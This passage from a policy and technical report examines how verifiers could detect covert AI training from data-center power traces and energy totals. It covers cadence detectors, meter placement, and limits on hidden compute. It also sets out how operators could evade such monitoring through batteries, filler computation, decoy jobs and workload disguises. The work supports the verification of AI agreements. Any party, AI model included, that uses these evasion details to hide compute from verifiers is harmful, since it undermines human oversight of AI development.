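where N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the frequency step chosen in frame j. There are 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the detector its name, finds the best one without trying them all. For every frequency in a frame, it keeps only the best path leading there and then extends it to the next frame.

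Suppose the training signal has five times the typical power in every frame. If it stays at one frequency, the path that follows it scores 1.61. If it moves one step 12 times during the five minutes, a penalty of 12/36 lowers the score to 1.28. If it moves at every opportunity, the penalty is 35/36 and the score is 0.64.

Finally, the detector needs to compare the score with a threshold, because the search returns a best path even through pure noise. Kimpson and colleagues simulated honest data centers and set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of honest traces exceeded. One example of pure serving scored 0.73, so the detector would not flag it.

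In the main test, one large training run used 90% of the AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The honest comparison site ran the same small jobs but replaced the large run with serving. The detector caught all the large runs when their cadence was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted as widely as the simulation allowed. A conventional test for a fixed peak caught 98% of steady runs, but only 59% after a small drift and 23% after a moderate one. An idealised test, given the exact statistics of both kinds of site, caught every run.

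The 1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because each result rests on only 200 honest traces, at most two of which were flagged. The true rate could be a few times higher or lower. Even at exactly 1%, a verifier that investigated every flagged five-minute window would visit an honest site about three times a day.

### The minimum meter

The meter itself can be quite ordinary. Kimpson and colleagues varied how often it took a reading and how long it averaged over each one:

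| Readings per second | Averaging time per reading | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Averaging power over a whole training iteration hides the swings between computation and communication. If a run computes and communicates once a second, every one-second average includes one high phase and one low phase, so all the averages are nearly the same. To detect the swings, the verifier needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

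The figure of two readings a second applies only if the meter doesn't filter out fast variation before sampling. At that rate, a meter can directly follow cycles only up to 1 Hz. Without a filter, faster cycles appear in the data at false, lower frequencies, where the detector finds them. Many digital instruments filter out fast variation to prevent this effect, and a meter with a sharp filter of that kind would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. The ten readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues consider realistic would be enough in either case.

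The cadence also has to reach the meter. In the simulations, power equipment that removed half of it barely affected detection. Equipment that removed 90% or more around the middle of the band cut detection to between 45% and 63%. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the load entirely, but the simulations did not include this case.

### What disguise achieves and what it costs

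Kimpson and colleagues next assumed an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, but can't tamper with the meter. They simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95% of the training in 43 of them. The fixed-peak tests did much worse. They missed 88% of the training under one disguise that did not slow the chips.

The strongest disguise they found hid training from the line-following detector in 73% of five-minute windows. But a large run lasts for weeks, and a verifier can accumulate evidence. For each window, the researchers calculate p, which is roughly the share of 5,000 honest windows that score at least as high. They convert it into a weight,

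e = 1 / (2√p),

and multiply the weights together as the windows pass. A window that only 1% of honest windows match has a weight of 5, while a middling window has a weight of about 0.7. The test raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Two windows that outscore all 5,000 honest ones are enough, since each has a weight of about 35. An honest site produces weights that average one, so if its windows are independent, its chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, the test raised three false alarms.

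Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the simulated runs it missed on the first day, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would not flag them even if it ran for 90 days or longer. The disguise works this well only at some iteration speeds, but an operator training at one of those speeds could hide the entire run.

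Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model of 30 million parameters with and without this disguise, and the disguised training needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. When they tuned the training settings separately for each case, it still needed 81% more. Another disguise, which hid fewer windows, needed 267% more compute, and the test detected every run that used it within six hours.

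An extra 93% means nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice the time. That might deter a company with competitors, but it might not deter a government that considered the model vital. The figure is uncertain for large models because nobody has published the same measurement at the scale of Llama 3 405B, which has more than 13,000 times as many parameters as the model in the experiment. The experiment also tested only eight disguises, so another might work with less overhead.

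### Innocent loads with the same rhythm

Loads other than training can also produce a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a repetitive scientific calculation, a server that receives requests in regular waves, and a job that carries out every step of training but discards the result. Three classifiers that used much more information than the path score alone all labelled the five loads as training in at least 97% of traces.

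Better software could not fix this, because a test that uses only the power trace cannot distinguish two loads that produce the same trace. Faster readings would not separate training from the job that discards its results either, because the chips do the same work in both cases. An operator hiding a run has no reason to imitate training, so the practical problem is that an honest operator's ordinary work may look like training.

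Measurements on real hardware show that such work exists. Wang, Singh and colleagues (*LLM-PowerTrace*, 2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs ten times a second in 405 serving runs. When a server handled a fixed number of requests at a time, the requests in each group started together and finished at about the same time, and then the next group started. The power therefore rose and fell in a regular cycle, about as long as the average time needed to answer a request.

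Whether this cycle would confuse the detector depends on how long the answers are. At an assumed 60 tokens (word fragments) a second, a 100-token answer would take 1.7 seconds, so the cycle would repeat at 0.6 Hz, within the detector's band. With 1,000-token answers it would repeat at 0.06 Hz, well below the band. Real users send requests at irregular times and many servers run out of step, which should blur the rhythm across a building. Large batches of similar requests, such as a company's overnight tests of a new model, could preserve the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues list such batch work, and groups of servers that only read prompts, among the permitted loads that might look like training.

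A chip's own power management can also create a rhythm in its power use. In measurements, a single NVIDIA A100 showed such a cycle, between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, whenever the load varied. This should matter less across a large site, because the controllers of separate chips are not synchronised. The combined swing of N independent controllers grows roughly with the square root of N, while the swing of a synchronised training run grows with N. With 10,000 chips, the training swing would be about 100 times larger relative to the controllers' swing than it is on one chip.

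Scientists searching for gravitational waves have a similar problem with hum from their own instruments, so they keep a catalogue of known frequencies to ignore. A verifier could make such a list for each site, but would need access to the hardware and could no longer detect training at the listed frequencies. Cheerla reports a cycle of about 0.40 Hz from Dominion's grid. This is in the same range as the A100's controller, so frequency alone could not distinguish the two.

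### Simulated sites and real ones

No one has published a test of this detector on a real data center. The training traces come from a model by Ko and Zhu, who could compare it with public power traces only qualitatively. The serving traces have weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues did not check them against measured power. The false-alarm rate depends directly on the serving traces, since the threshold comes from simulated honest sites. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a real verifier should set the threshold from the site's own traces, recorded when the site is known to be running no training.

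Some published measurements support the simulated training signal. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) contains power recordings from eight servers that trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model together, and all eight show regular drops in a square-wave pattern. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares a rack of several servers with servers working alone. In the rack, 30% of the variation in power fell between 0.2 and 1 Hz, compared with less than 4% in the single servers. The rack recording lasts only 152 seconds and its scale is relative, so it indicates the signal's frequency range but not its strength.

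The difference between the rack and the single servers also explains why tests on one chip cannot replace a test on a building. A lone chip has no other chips to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's draw of about 370 watts varied by only a few watts with each iteration. Power drops much further in a synchronised cluster, so a single-chip experiment understates the signal that a building's meter would record. It also leaves out things that could obscure the signal, such as cooling equipment, power conversion and thousands of unrelated jobs.

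Training iterations at some sites may also be too slow for the detector. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers iterations of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz. Any iteration longer than about 3.3 seconds puts the main cadence below 0.3 Hz, the lower limit of the search. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but the detector would then follow a drifting cadence less closely.

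An agreement may allow some training, which would make the detector's answer less useful. If a site may fine-tune models or run training jobs below a compute limit, those permitted jobs also produce lines in the spectrum. A detected cadence would then be expected, and the verifier would need to know how large the run behind it was. That depends on the amount of computation, the subject of Kimpson and colleagues in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

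## How well energy use bounds the amount of compute

A verifier cannot infer the size of a run from a training detector's alarm. The detector that follows the iteration cadence would respond the same way to a permitted fine-tuning job and to a run far above a compute limit. A verifier could use the cadence to count a run's iterations, but not the operations in each one, which depend on model and batch size. Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work, as Kimpson does, can reveal that undeclared work is running but not how much computing it involves.

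To check a compute limit, the verifier needs a measurement that adds up over time. Energy is the obvious candidate, because every operation uses some and a meter can record the total for months. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues investigate how tightly the energy total bounds the number of operations when the operator is trying to hide some of them.

### Why one reading fits many workloads

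Their model splits a chip's power draw into two parts:

P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws whether or not it computes. Over a whole period this becomes

E = r × C + E₀,

where E is the total energy, C the number of operations, r the average energy per operation, and E₀ the energy that went on overhead. A verifier who knew r and E₀ could subtract the overhead, divide by r and obtain C.

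But r depends on what the chip is doing. A transistor uses energy mainly when it switches. Longer numbers make more transistors switch, and multiplying zeros switches very few. The energy also rises with the square of the supply voltage, which the chip adjusts along with its clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues measured how number format, data and memory location affect the energy use of an NVIDIA A100 by having it multiply matrices in 60 combinations of the three. They could not control the clock, so they took the effect of voltage from the literature.

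| What changes | Factor by which energy per operation varies |
|---|---|
| Number format (8-bit to 32-bit) | 13.5 |
| Values of the data | 1.9 |
| Where the data sit in memory | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (not measured) |

Operations on 8-bit zeros used the least energy, 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. Operations on 32-bit numbers chosen to switch as many transistors as possible used the most, 19.5 picojoules each, or about 25 times as much.

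The 90-day run in the earlier masking examples consumed about 193 GWh. If A100s had spent all that energy multiplying matrices at full speed, they could have performed between 3.6 × 10^25 and 8.8 × 10^26 operations. A limit of 10^26 falls inside that range, so the verifier could not determine from the energy total alone whether the operator had kept to it. If the verifier could confirm that the chips used 16-bit numbers, which are common in training, the range would narrow to between 3.2 × 10^26 and 6.3 × 10^26.

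Energy use limits how much compute a small site could have done. At 1.10 picojoules per operation, the lowest 16-bit figure the team measured, 10^26 operations take about 31 GWh. A site whose A100s used less than that in total could not have reached the limit with 16-bit work. Newer chips need less energy per operation, so each chip type would need its own figure. Large sites with plenty of permitted work are harder to check, because that work accounts for most of the energy and the verifier has to decide whether it accounts for all of it.

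### The largest amount of hidden compute

Kimpson and colleagues study that case assuming, in the verifier's favour, that the operator cannot falsify the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. Without the second assumption, all the energy allowed for the declared work could have gone to something else.

The operator declares C_dec operations. The verifier knows only that each of them cost between r_low and r_high, and that the overhead lay within a band of width ΔE₀. Hidden work can only add to the energy total, so the verifier raises an alarm when the total exceeds the most that honest work could have used, which is C_dec operations at r_high plus the highest overhead. If the declared work was in fact cheap and the overhead low, there is room under that threshold for hidden operations. At a cost of r_hid each, the most that fit are

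[(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_hid.

To compare machines of different sizes, Kimpson and colleagues divide this by the number of operations the machine could perform over the same period at its published top speed in the declared format. They write h for the declared work as a fraction of that capacity. The energy limit on hidden work then becomes a straight line,

s·h + b,

where s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hid, and b is the uncertain overhead power divided by r_hid times the chip's top speed. More declared work means more uncertainty about energy, and so more cover.

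Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that the chip processes γ times as fast as the declared one, the remaining time holds at most (1 − h)·γ. Both limits apply, so the largest hidden compute that the verifier cannot exclude is

β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ].

A β of 0.5 means the operator could have hidden up to half of what the machine can do in the declared format without raising an alarm.

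Watching for longer does not reduce β. Random meter errors average out over weeks, so Kimpson and colleagues ignore them, but the uncertainty about r remains because the operator chooses the format, the data and the clock speed. The cadence test, by contrast, can accumulate evidence from one five-minute window to the next.

### The worst case on an A100

For an A100 whose declared work uses 16-bit numbers, the measured cost ran from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The cheapest hidden work was 8-bit, at 0.51 picojoules. This figure is lower than the 0.79 for 8-bit zeros in the first experiment because it leaves out the chip's baseline power, which the chip would draw anyway. The idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on how recently it had worked, and an allowance for meter error widened the band to 41.2 watts. The chip's published top speed is 312 trillion operations a second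 in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit. These figures give

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14,

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26,

γ = 624 / 312 = 2.

The table shows the two limits at several levels of declared work:

| Declared work, h | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
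| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case is at h = 0.42, where the two limits meet. The declared work there is 131 trillion operations a second, which alone could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. That 143-watt range plus the 41 watts of uncertain overhead leaves 184 watts unexplained, enough for about 361 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. This ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden work runs in the faster 8-bit format.

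The worst case is close to normal conditions, because training often achieves around 40% of a chip's peak and an honest operator's declared work could easily fall near h = 0.42. The time limit is probably too generous there, since a chip that reaches 40% of its peak may still be in use the whole time, partly waiting for data. The formula allows for the operator having found a way to finish the declared work faster.

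The formula also assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use the least possible energy at the same time. Nobody has shown that one chip can achieve this. Kimpson and colleagues built a test case in which an A100 did the declared work plus extra work equal to 0.41 of its capacity without exceeding the energy threshold. For the same amount of declared work, the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is too large for a verifier to rely on energy alone.

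### What more disclosure buys

To reduce β, the verifier has to narrow one of the uncertain quantities. Kimpson and colleagues work through a series of steps, each of which keeps the previous ones in place:

| What the verifier has | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Power readings and a check of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also re-executes the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
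| Also assumes that hidden work costs as much per operation as a measured AI workload | 0.071 |
| Also assumes that the chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

Re-execution means running the declared work again, with the same data, on chips that the verifier controls and measuring the energy used. The range from r_low to r_high then shrinks to the difference in energy per operation between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume this difference is 0.05 picojoules. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2% or 3% of those on the first, which would allow a slightly smaller difference and a β of 0.29 to 0.32. If the verifier's chips came from another manufacturer and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

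The step works only if the verifier knows how fast the operator's chips were clocked. Voltage rises with clock speed, and the same job can use about 1.5 times as much energy at a high voltage as at a low one. A verifier who re-executes the work without knowing the original clock speed gets a β of about 1, hardly better than before. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the operator cannot alter, the site could lock the clocks by policy, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the frequency from radio emissions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is ready for use.

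The last two steps in the table require no further disclosure, but they rest on assumptions about what a cheating operator would do, which the verifier cannot check. The 0.51 picojoules for hidden work comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. For a more realistic figure, the team measured 8-bit versions of part of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text. This used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same unexplained energy would cover only a fifth as many operations. But the figure comes from two configurations of one model, and other useful work might use less energy. The final step, from 0.071 to 0.059, rules out the very low idle draw of a cold chip. If a trusted sensor measured the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

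Assuming instead that anyone hiding a frontier training run would use 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit training would not produce a competitive model, β is 0.66 with the format check alone and 0.23 with re-execution.

β is a fraction, so the amount it represents grows with the site. Suppose the single-chip result held for a site with 10,000 A100s. Over 90 days, the site could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit. With a β of 0.66 it could hide 1.6 × 10^25, more than the 10^25 operations that the EU's AI Act uses as a threshold for the largest models. Re-execution would cut this to 5.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. But a site with 20,000 chips could hide more than 10^25 even then. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their result holds for a whole site, because the operator could choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips. A meter on the building's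 feed would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which widen the uncertain overhead.

A power trace reveals the level and timing of a site's activity, whereas re-execution requires disclosing the code, the data and often the model itself, all of which would need protection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose re-executing work on small clusters that both sides help to secure, so that the verifier can check the work against the declaration but cannot copy it. The verifier would then add up the checked work and compare it with a total estimated from power meters or similar sensors. They call this compute accounting, and note that much of what it needs does not yet exist, including tamper-proof enclosures for the servers and a good way to predict how much power a given workload should draw.

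*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that under compute accounting, the operator only has to show that too few unverified operations remain for a violation. If the limit is 10^26 operations and the unexplained capacity is 10^25, that capacity is too small for a violation. The paper also suggests restricting the connections between groups of chips to reduce the need for complete accounts. A group with slow links to the rest of the site cannot take part in a larger parallel training run, however inaccurate its accounts are.

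### Estimating operations from external signals

The formula for β describes the worst an operator could do, but ordinary training is much more predictable. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured almost 3,000 honest training runs on six types of GPU. MFU, or model FLOPs utilisation, is the rate at which a chip performs the operations its model needs, as a fraction of the chip's peak rate. On each type of GPU, power rose roughly in a straight line with MFU, which predicted power to within about 10% on average. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, so disclosing these two settings makes even an honest operator's power use much easier to predict.

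The study predicts power from compute, but a verifier must estimate compute from power, which is harder. Between the smallest and largest batches, useful operations rose by a factor of 36 to 72, while power rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 2. An A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4% MFU (useful operations as a share of the chip's peak) and 307 watts at 28%. A single line fitted to all A100 runs rises by about 4.5 watts per percentage point of MFU. The average error in predicted power for that chip was 11%, or about 34 watts when it was drawing 307. That error corresponds to 7.5 percentage points of MFU, more than a quarter of the operations the chip was performing.

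In *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory estimated compute from energy use on a small hobbyist computer that draws at most 25 watts. The method takes the energy the chip uses above its idle level, subtracts an allowance for moving data and for other overhead, and divides the rest by a fixed energy per operation. The fellow set these constants using training jobs with known operation counts, then tested the method on other jobs. The average error across 21 training jobs was 4.5%, but in 59% of the 200 random splits between calibration and test jobs, at least one test job was off by more than 10%.

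The fellow then repeated the experiment on a server with two V100s, an older type of data-center GPU. The estimator used three signals from the GPUs' own sensors: power, how often the memory was active, and the traffic on the link between the two chips. On 88 training jobs, its median error was 15.1%. Using only the power signal lowered the median error to 12.9%, and a small neural network using all three signals lowered it to 10.4%.

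These errors are much smaller than the worst-case β because all the jobs were similar, honest training runs. Every job used 16-bit numbers and kept both GPUs busy at least 80% of the time, so the energy per operation varied far less than it could if a chip's operator were trying to mislead the verifier.

The fellow also tried five ways of misleading the estimator, excluding any that would more than double the GPU time. The strongest raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst single case the estimate of operations was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate on jobs that weren't disguised but also the easiest to mislead. In another test, the monitoring software recorded one training job as four separate ones, so a verifier enforcing a limit on each run would have to add up related jobs. The fellow worked on both the estimator and the attempts to mislead it, so an independent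 team with more time might find larger errors.

For an agreement, the size of the error matters mainly near the limit. The Jetson study suggests judging such an estimator by how often it puts a run on the wrong side of a threshold, since an inspector may prefer false alarms to missed violations. To catch a run that just reached the limit but was undercounted by 41%, the verifier would have to investigate every run estimated at 59% of the limit or more. Many honest operators training at two-thirds of the limit would then be inspected, and would probably have to disclose more about their runs to clear themselves.

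## When masking defeats verification, and when it does not

Even if an operator leaves its power signature alone, a verifier gets only a rough figure for compute from it. Masking removes part of what the trace does contain, so it may seem that a country can have secure labs or verifiable agreements, but not both. Written out, the argument is:

1. A collector and a verifier read the same signal, the site's power signature.
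2. A mask that hides the signal from the collector also hides it from the verifier.
3. The verifier has no adequate substitute for the signal.
4. Protecting labs from espionage therefore weakens the monitoring of compute limits.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether they are true depends mostly on where the verifier's meter is and what else the verifier may inspect.

### Which side of the battery the meter is on

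A collector and a verifier both look for the swings in power as chips compute and pause, but they can measure them at different points. A collector usually works from outside the site, using records stolen from a utility or a sensor near the substation. An agreement can let a verifier install a meter on the operator's premises. The masking equipment often sits between these two measuring points.

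In the earlier example, a battery at the building's feed turns a load that swings between 100 MW and 70 MW into a steady 89.5 MW from the grid, and a collector at the substation records a flat line. But the chips are still doing the same work, so a meter between the battery and the chips records the full 30 MW swing. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the battery's cable would also work. To flatten the load, the battery has to discharge and recharge in time with the training. Here, that meter would read 10.5 MW flowing out of the battery, then 19.5 MW flowing in, once a second.

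The battery's cable is in one respect the better place for a meter, because the reading there contains the whole swing without the steady 89.5 MW from the grid. That reading doesn't show how much energy the site uses, so a verifier who wants totals would also need a meter on the grid side. Added together, the two readings give the chips' draw, apart from conversion losses: 89.5 + 10.5 = 100 MW when the battery discharges, and 89.5 − 19.5 = 70 MW when it charges.

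This works only if no other source feeds the chips. A generator or a second battery wired in between the meter and the chips could fill the dips before the meter registered them, so inspectors would have to know the building's wiring and check for hidden cables. Baker and colleagues cite a precedent: International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities, sometimes during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes.

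Nobody seems to have published a test of either placement, even in simulation. The electrical reasoning is simple, though, and getting the operator to agree to the meter will probably be harder than making it work.

Storage inside the racks is worse for the verifier. It smooths the power draw measured anywhere outside the rack, so the meter has to go inside the cabinet, between the storage and the servers. This takes the same number of meters as ordinary rack metering, but inspectors would have to open cabinets that hold the lab's most sensitive hardware, both to install the meters and to check them later. If the storage is in each server's power supply, the verifier needs a sensor per server or even per chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that one device for every AI chip would mean making and installing millions of them, but that far fewer, perhaps one per rack, would be enough if the verifier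 accepted larger errors.

Sensors closer to a chip record more information that is useful to a spy. An agreement could avoid much of this problem by requiring operators to install new energy storage at the row or building level, so that the meter can stay outside the racks.

### Masks that are part of the computation

Batteries and generators change where the chips' electricity comes from, while filler computation, power caps and mixed workloads change how much the chips draw. A verifier cannot get around those last three masks by moving the meter closer to the chips, and the second premise is largely true for them.

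Filler and mixed load hide less than one might expect, though. In one set of simulations, Kimpson and colleagues had the operator raise the power of the exchange phase towards that of the computing phase, as filler does. In another, they mixed the large training run with other load until it made up only 20% of the AI power. The detector caught every run at every setting in both sets. It responds to regularity, so even a weak swing is enough if it keeps repeating. A collector with the same software and an equally fast meter could detect the runs just as well.

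Filler is a bigger problem for a verifier that adds up energy. In the earlier example, filler used 22.7 GWh over 90 days. If part of the filler the operator reported was undeclared computation, the meter would read the same. At the energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for 16-bit work on an A100, 22.7 GWh would be enough for 3.7 × 10^25 to 7.4 × 10^25 operations, a large share of a 10^26 limit. The verifier would have to treat filler as declared work and re-run samples of it on its own chips. That should be easier than re-running a training job, because filler contains no secrets and the two sides could agree on the exact calculation in advance.

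One protective measure is plainly incompatible with monitoring. To stop a rival from dating its training runs, a lab could fill the gaps between them with decoys, which are jobs that go through every step of training and discard the result. Decoys are useless to an operator hiding a run, but they help a lab that fears only spies, because the spies can no longer tell real runs from false ones. The verifier can't tell them apart either, so an honest site would look like a cheating one for months under a ban on training. If the rule were a compute limit instead, the verifier would have to count the decoys as real.

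The table shows what each observer can still read when an operator uses one mask at a time. The entries for cadence assume several readings a second, and "ceiling" means the most power the site can draw.

| Observer's position | Battery for the building | Storage inside racks | Filler computation | Mixed workloads | On-site generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Heat | Heat | Heat, always near its maximum | Heat of all the work together | More heat than before |
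| Grid connection | Level, dates | Level, dates | Ceiling, perhaps a faint cadence | Combined level, often the cadence | Cadence, unless the site also has storage |
| Building feed, on the chips' side of any battery or generator | Level, dates, cadence | Level, dates | Ceiling, perhaps a faint cadence | Combined level, often the cadence | Level, dates, cadence |
| Inside the rack, past any storage | Level, dates, cadence | Level, dates, cadence | Ceiling, perhaps a faint cadence | That rack's jobs only | Level, dates, cadence |

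### What could replace the power signal

How much a mask hinders the verifier also depends on the verifier's other sources of information. Baker and colleagues drew on the research literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. The layers are largely independent, and each, in its complete form, could verify an agreement alone.

| Layer | How it would work | Effect of a power mask | Main weakness |
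|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip signs a record of what it ran | None | Attackers have often got around such features |
| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips | None | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Sensors help estimate the total work, and trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work | Weakens the estimate but not the re-runs | Imprecise, and much of the equipment does not exist |
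| Whistleblower programs | Staff report breaches to the verifier | None | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | None | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | A state's agencies spy on the other side | Hides what they could measure from outside | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

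Masking power use affects the layer of analog sensors, which includes power meters, and monitoring by intelligence agencies from outside the site. A network tap comes closest to replacing the cadence that a mask hides in the power data. A tap between the chips could record the exchange of gradients directly, even if power use is smooth. But the verifier has to be able to read the traffic, so if the lab encrypts it, the lab would have to share the key, which is itself a security risk.

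Signed records from the chips could show more than any outside sensor, but they depend on the chips being secure. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, and many people work on a frontier model. Published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But a state could limit a forbidden run to a small, vetted group, and fewer people could need to know about it as AI takes over more of the research.

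Baker and colleagues think operators could probably get around the layers built on chips, taps and sensors until research advances a good deal. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that the vast majority of the approaches it surveyed needed years of work. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues sorted outside audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, and that an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

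A verifier currently has no proven technical substitute for the power signal, but that signal was never adequate alone. Baker and colleagues list classifying work by its power draw among 15 supplementary methods, because it is too coarse to fully achieve any of their verification goals. A battery does not hide total energy use, but that total sets only a loose bound on hidden compute. The cadence of the power draw is still valuable as an early warning, particularly because a verifier can obtain it without trusting the operator's hardware.

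The national intelligence agencies that would check compliance are also the ones the lab wants to keep out, so any good defense against espionage weakens this layer of verification, with or without a power mask. Measures aimed at people have a similar effect. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and small organisations as ways to evade whistleblower programs, and a lab might adopt both purely to stop leaks. These ordinary precautions could well hinder a verifier more than a battery that masks power use does.

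### Difficult sites and agreements

Without inspections, a verifier would be in the same position as an intelligence collector and would have to rely on national technical means, which according to Wasil and colleagues include energy monitoring. A state would use grid data to estimate the number of operations and check whether the site exceeds its permitted size. Wasil and colleagues compare this to economists using electricity consumption to question China's reported growth.

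A battery hardly affects the method, because it changes neither the monthly energy total nor the heat. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an operator could defeat outside monitoring by building inside a power plant or underground, or by pumping waste heat into a large body of water. If a lab did this to hide from foreign satellites, it would also defeat verification, because the verifier uses the same satellites. The parties could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as in the START nuclear treaty, but a lab that kept the promise would have to accept the spying.

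The verifier has no meter at a site the operator never declared, so masking at the declared sites makes no difference there. Even with a perfectly flat load, a secret 100 MW site would show up in the utility's records unless it had its own generators or was inside a power plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through their supply chain in preference to searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, and advances in distributed training could let many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each train a model together. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace.

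Nobody can tell from the substation whether an operator smooths its load for the grid or for secrecy, but a verifier with a meter on the chips' side of the smoothing equipment does not need to know. Banning smoothing would be a poor alternative because smoothing benefits the grid. An operator who smooths only for the grid has no obvious reason to refuse the meter, so a refusal would be some evidence of a breach but not proof, since a lab that fears espionage might also refuse.

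Sometimes one meter covers several users, or a mixture of training and serving. The detector may find a training run in the combined load, but the verifier still has to work out the run's size, and the power swing allows only a rough estimate. Published figures for the drop in power during the exchange phase range from about 30% to 95%, so a 10 MW swing could come from a run drawing anywhere from about 10 to 33 MW, or from a larger run with partial smoothing. Separate meters for each hall would narrow this range, but they would also reveal the activity of tenants outside the agreement, who may object.

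Operators are installing some of this equipment now, before any treaty exists, so its presence will not indicate whether they later cheat. But if a treaty asked each side to declare its past training, old utility records from a smoothed site could confirm the level and dates of power use but not the cadence. The verifier would also have to choose where to put the meter before recording the honest traces that set its alarm threshold, because a threshold set on the smoothed side would not work on the other. Moving a meter into a finished, shielded room could be expensive, though an operator could reduce that cost by leaving a connection point for a meter on the chips' side when it installs the battery.

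### The same trade-off in arms control

States have long faced a similar problem with weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states spend heavily on arming when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off because monitoring must reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing so much that it endangers the other.

In their model, one state may arm and a second may monitor it. In each period, the second state either offers a settlement of their disputes or starts a conflict, which can mean war or an arms race. The first decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms, at a cost k and with a probability λ of success. The second detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, which is higher if the first state cooperates. The first has no reason to cheat in secret if

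δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, and the second state can use it to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with its new weapons than after being caught and punished. δ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future payoffs.

With S = 1, k = 0.1, λ = 0.2, G = 3 and no discounting, the right side is 0.5, so τ must be at least 0.375. If the weapons are more valuable, with G = 5, τ must be at least 0.875. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

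Security sets a maximum on how open a state can be to inspection, because inspectors who can tell whether it is arming may also learn how to attack it. Above this maximum, the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating does not exceed the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the model would always allow a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because inspections could be as thorough as necessary.

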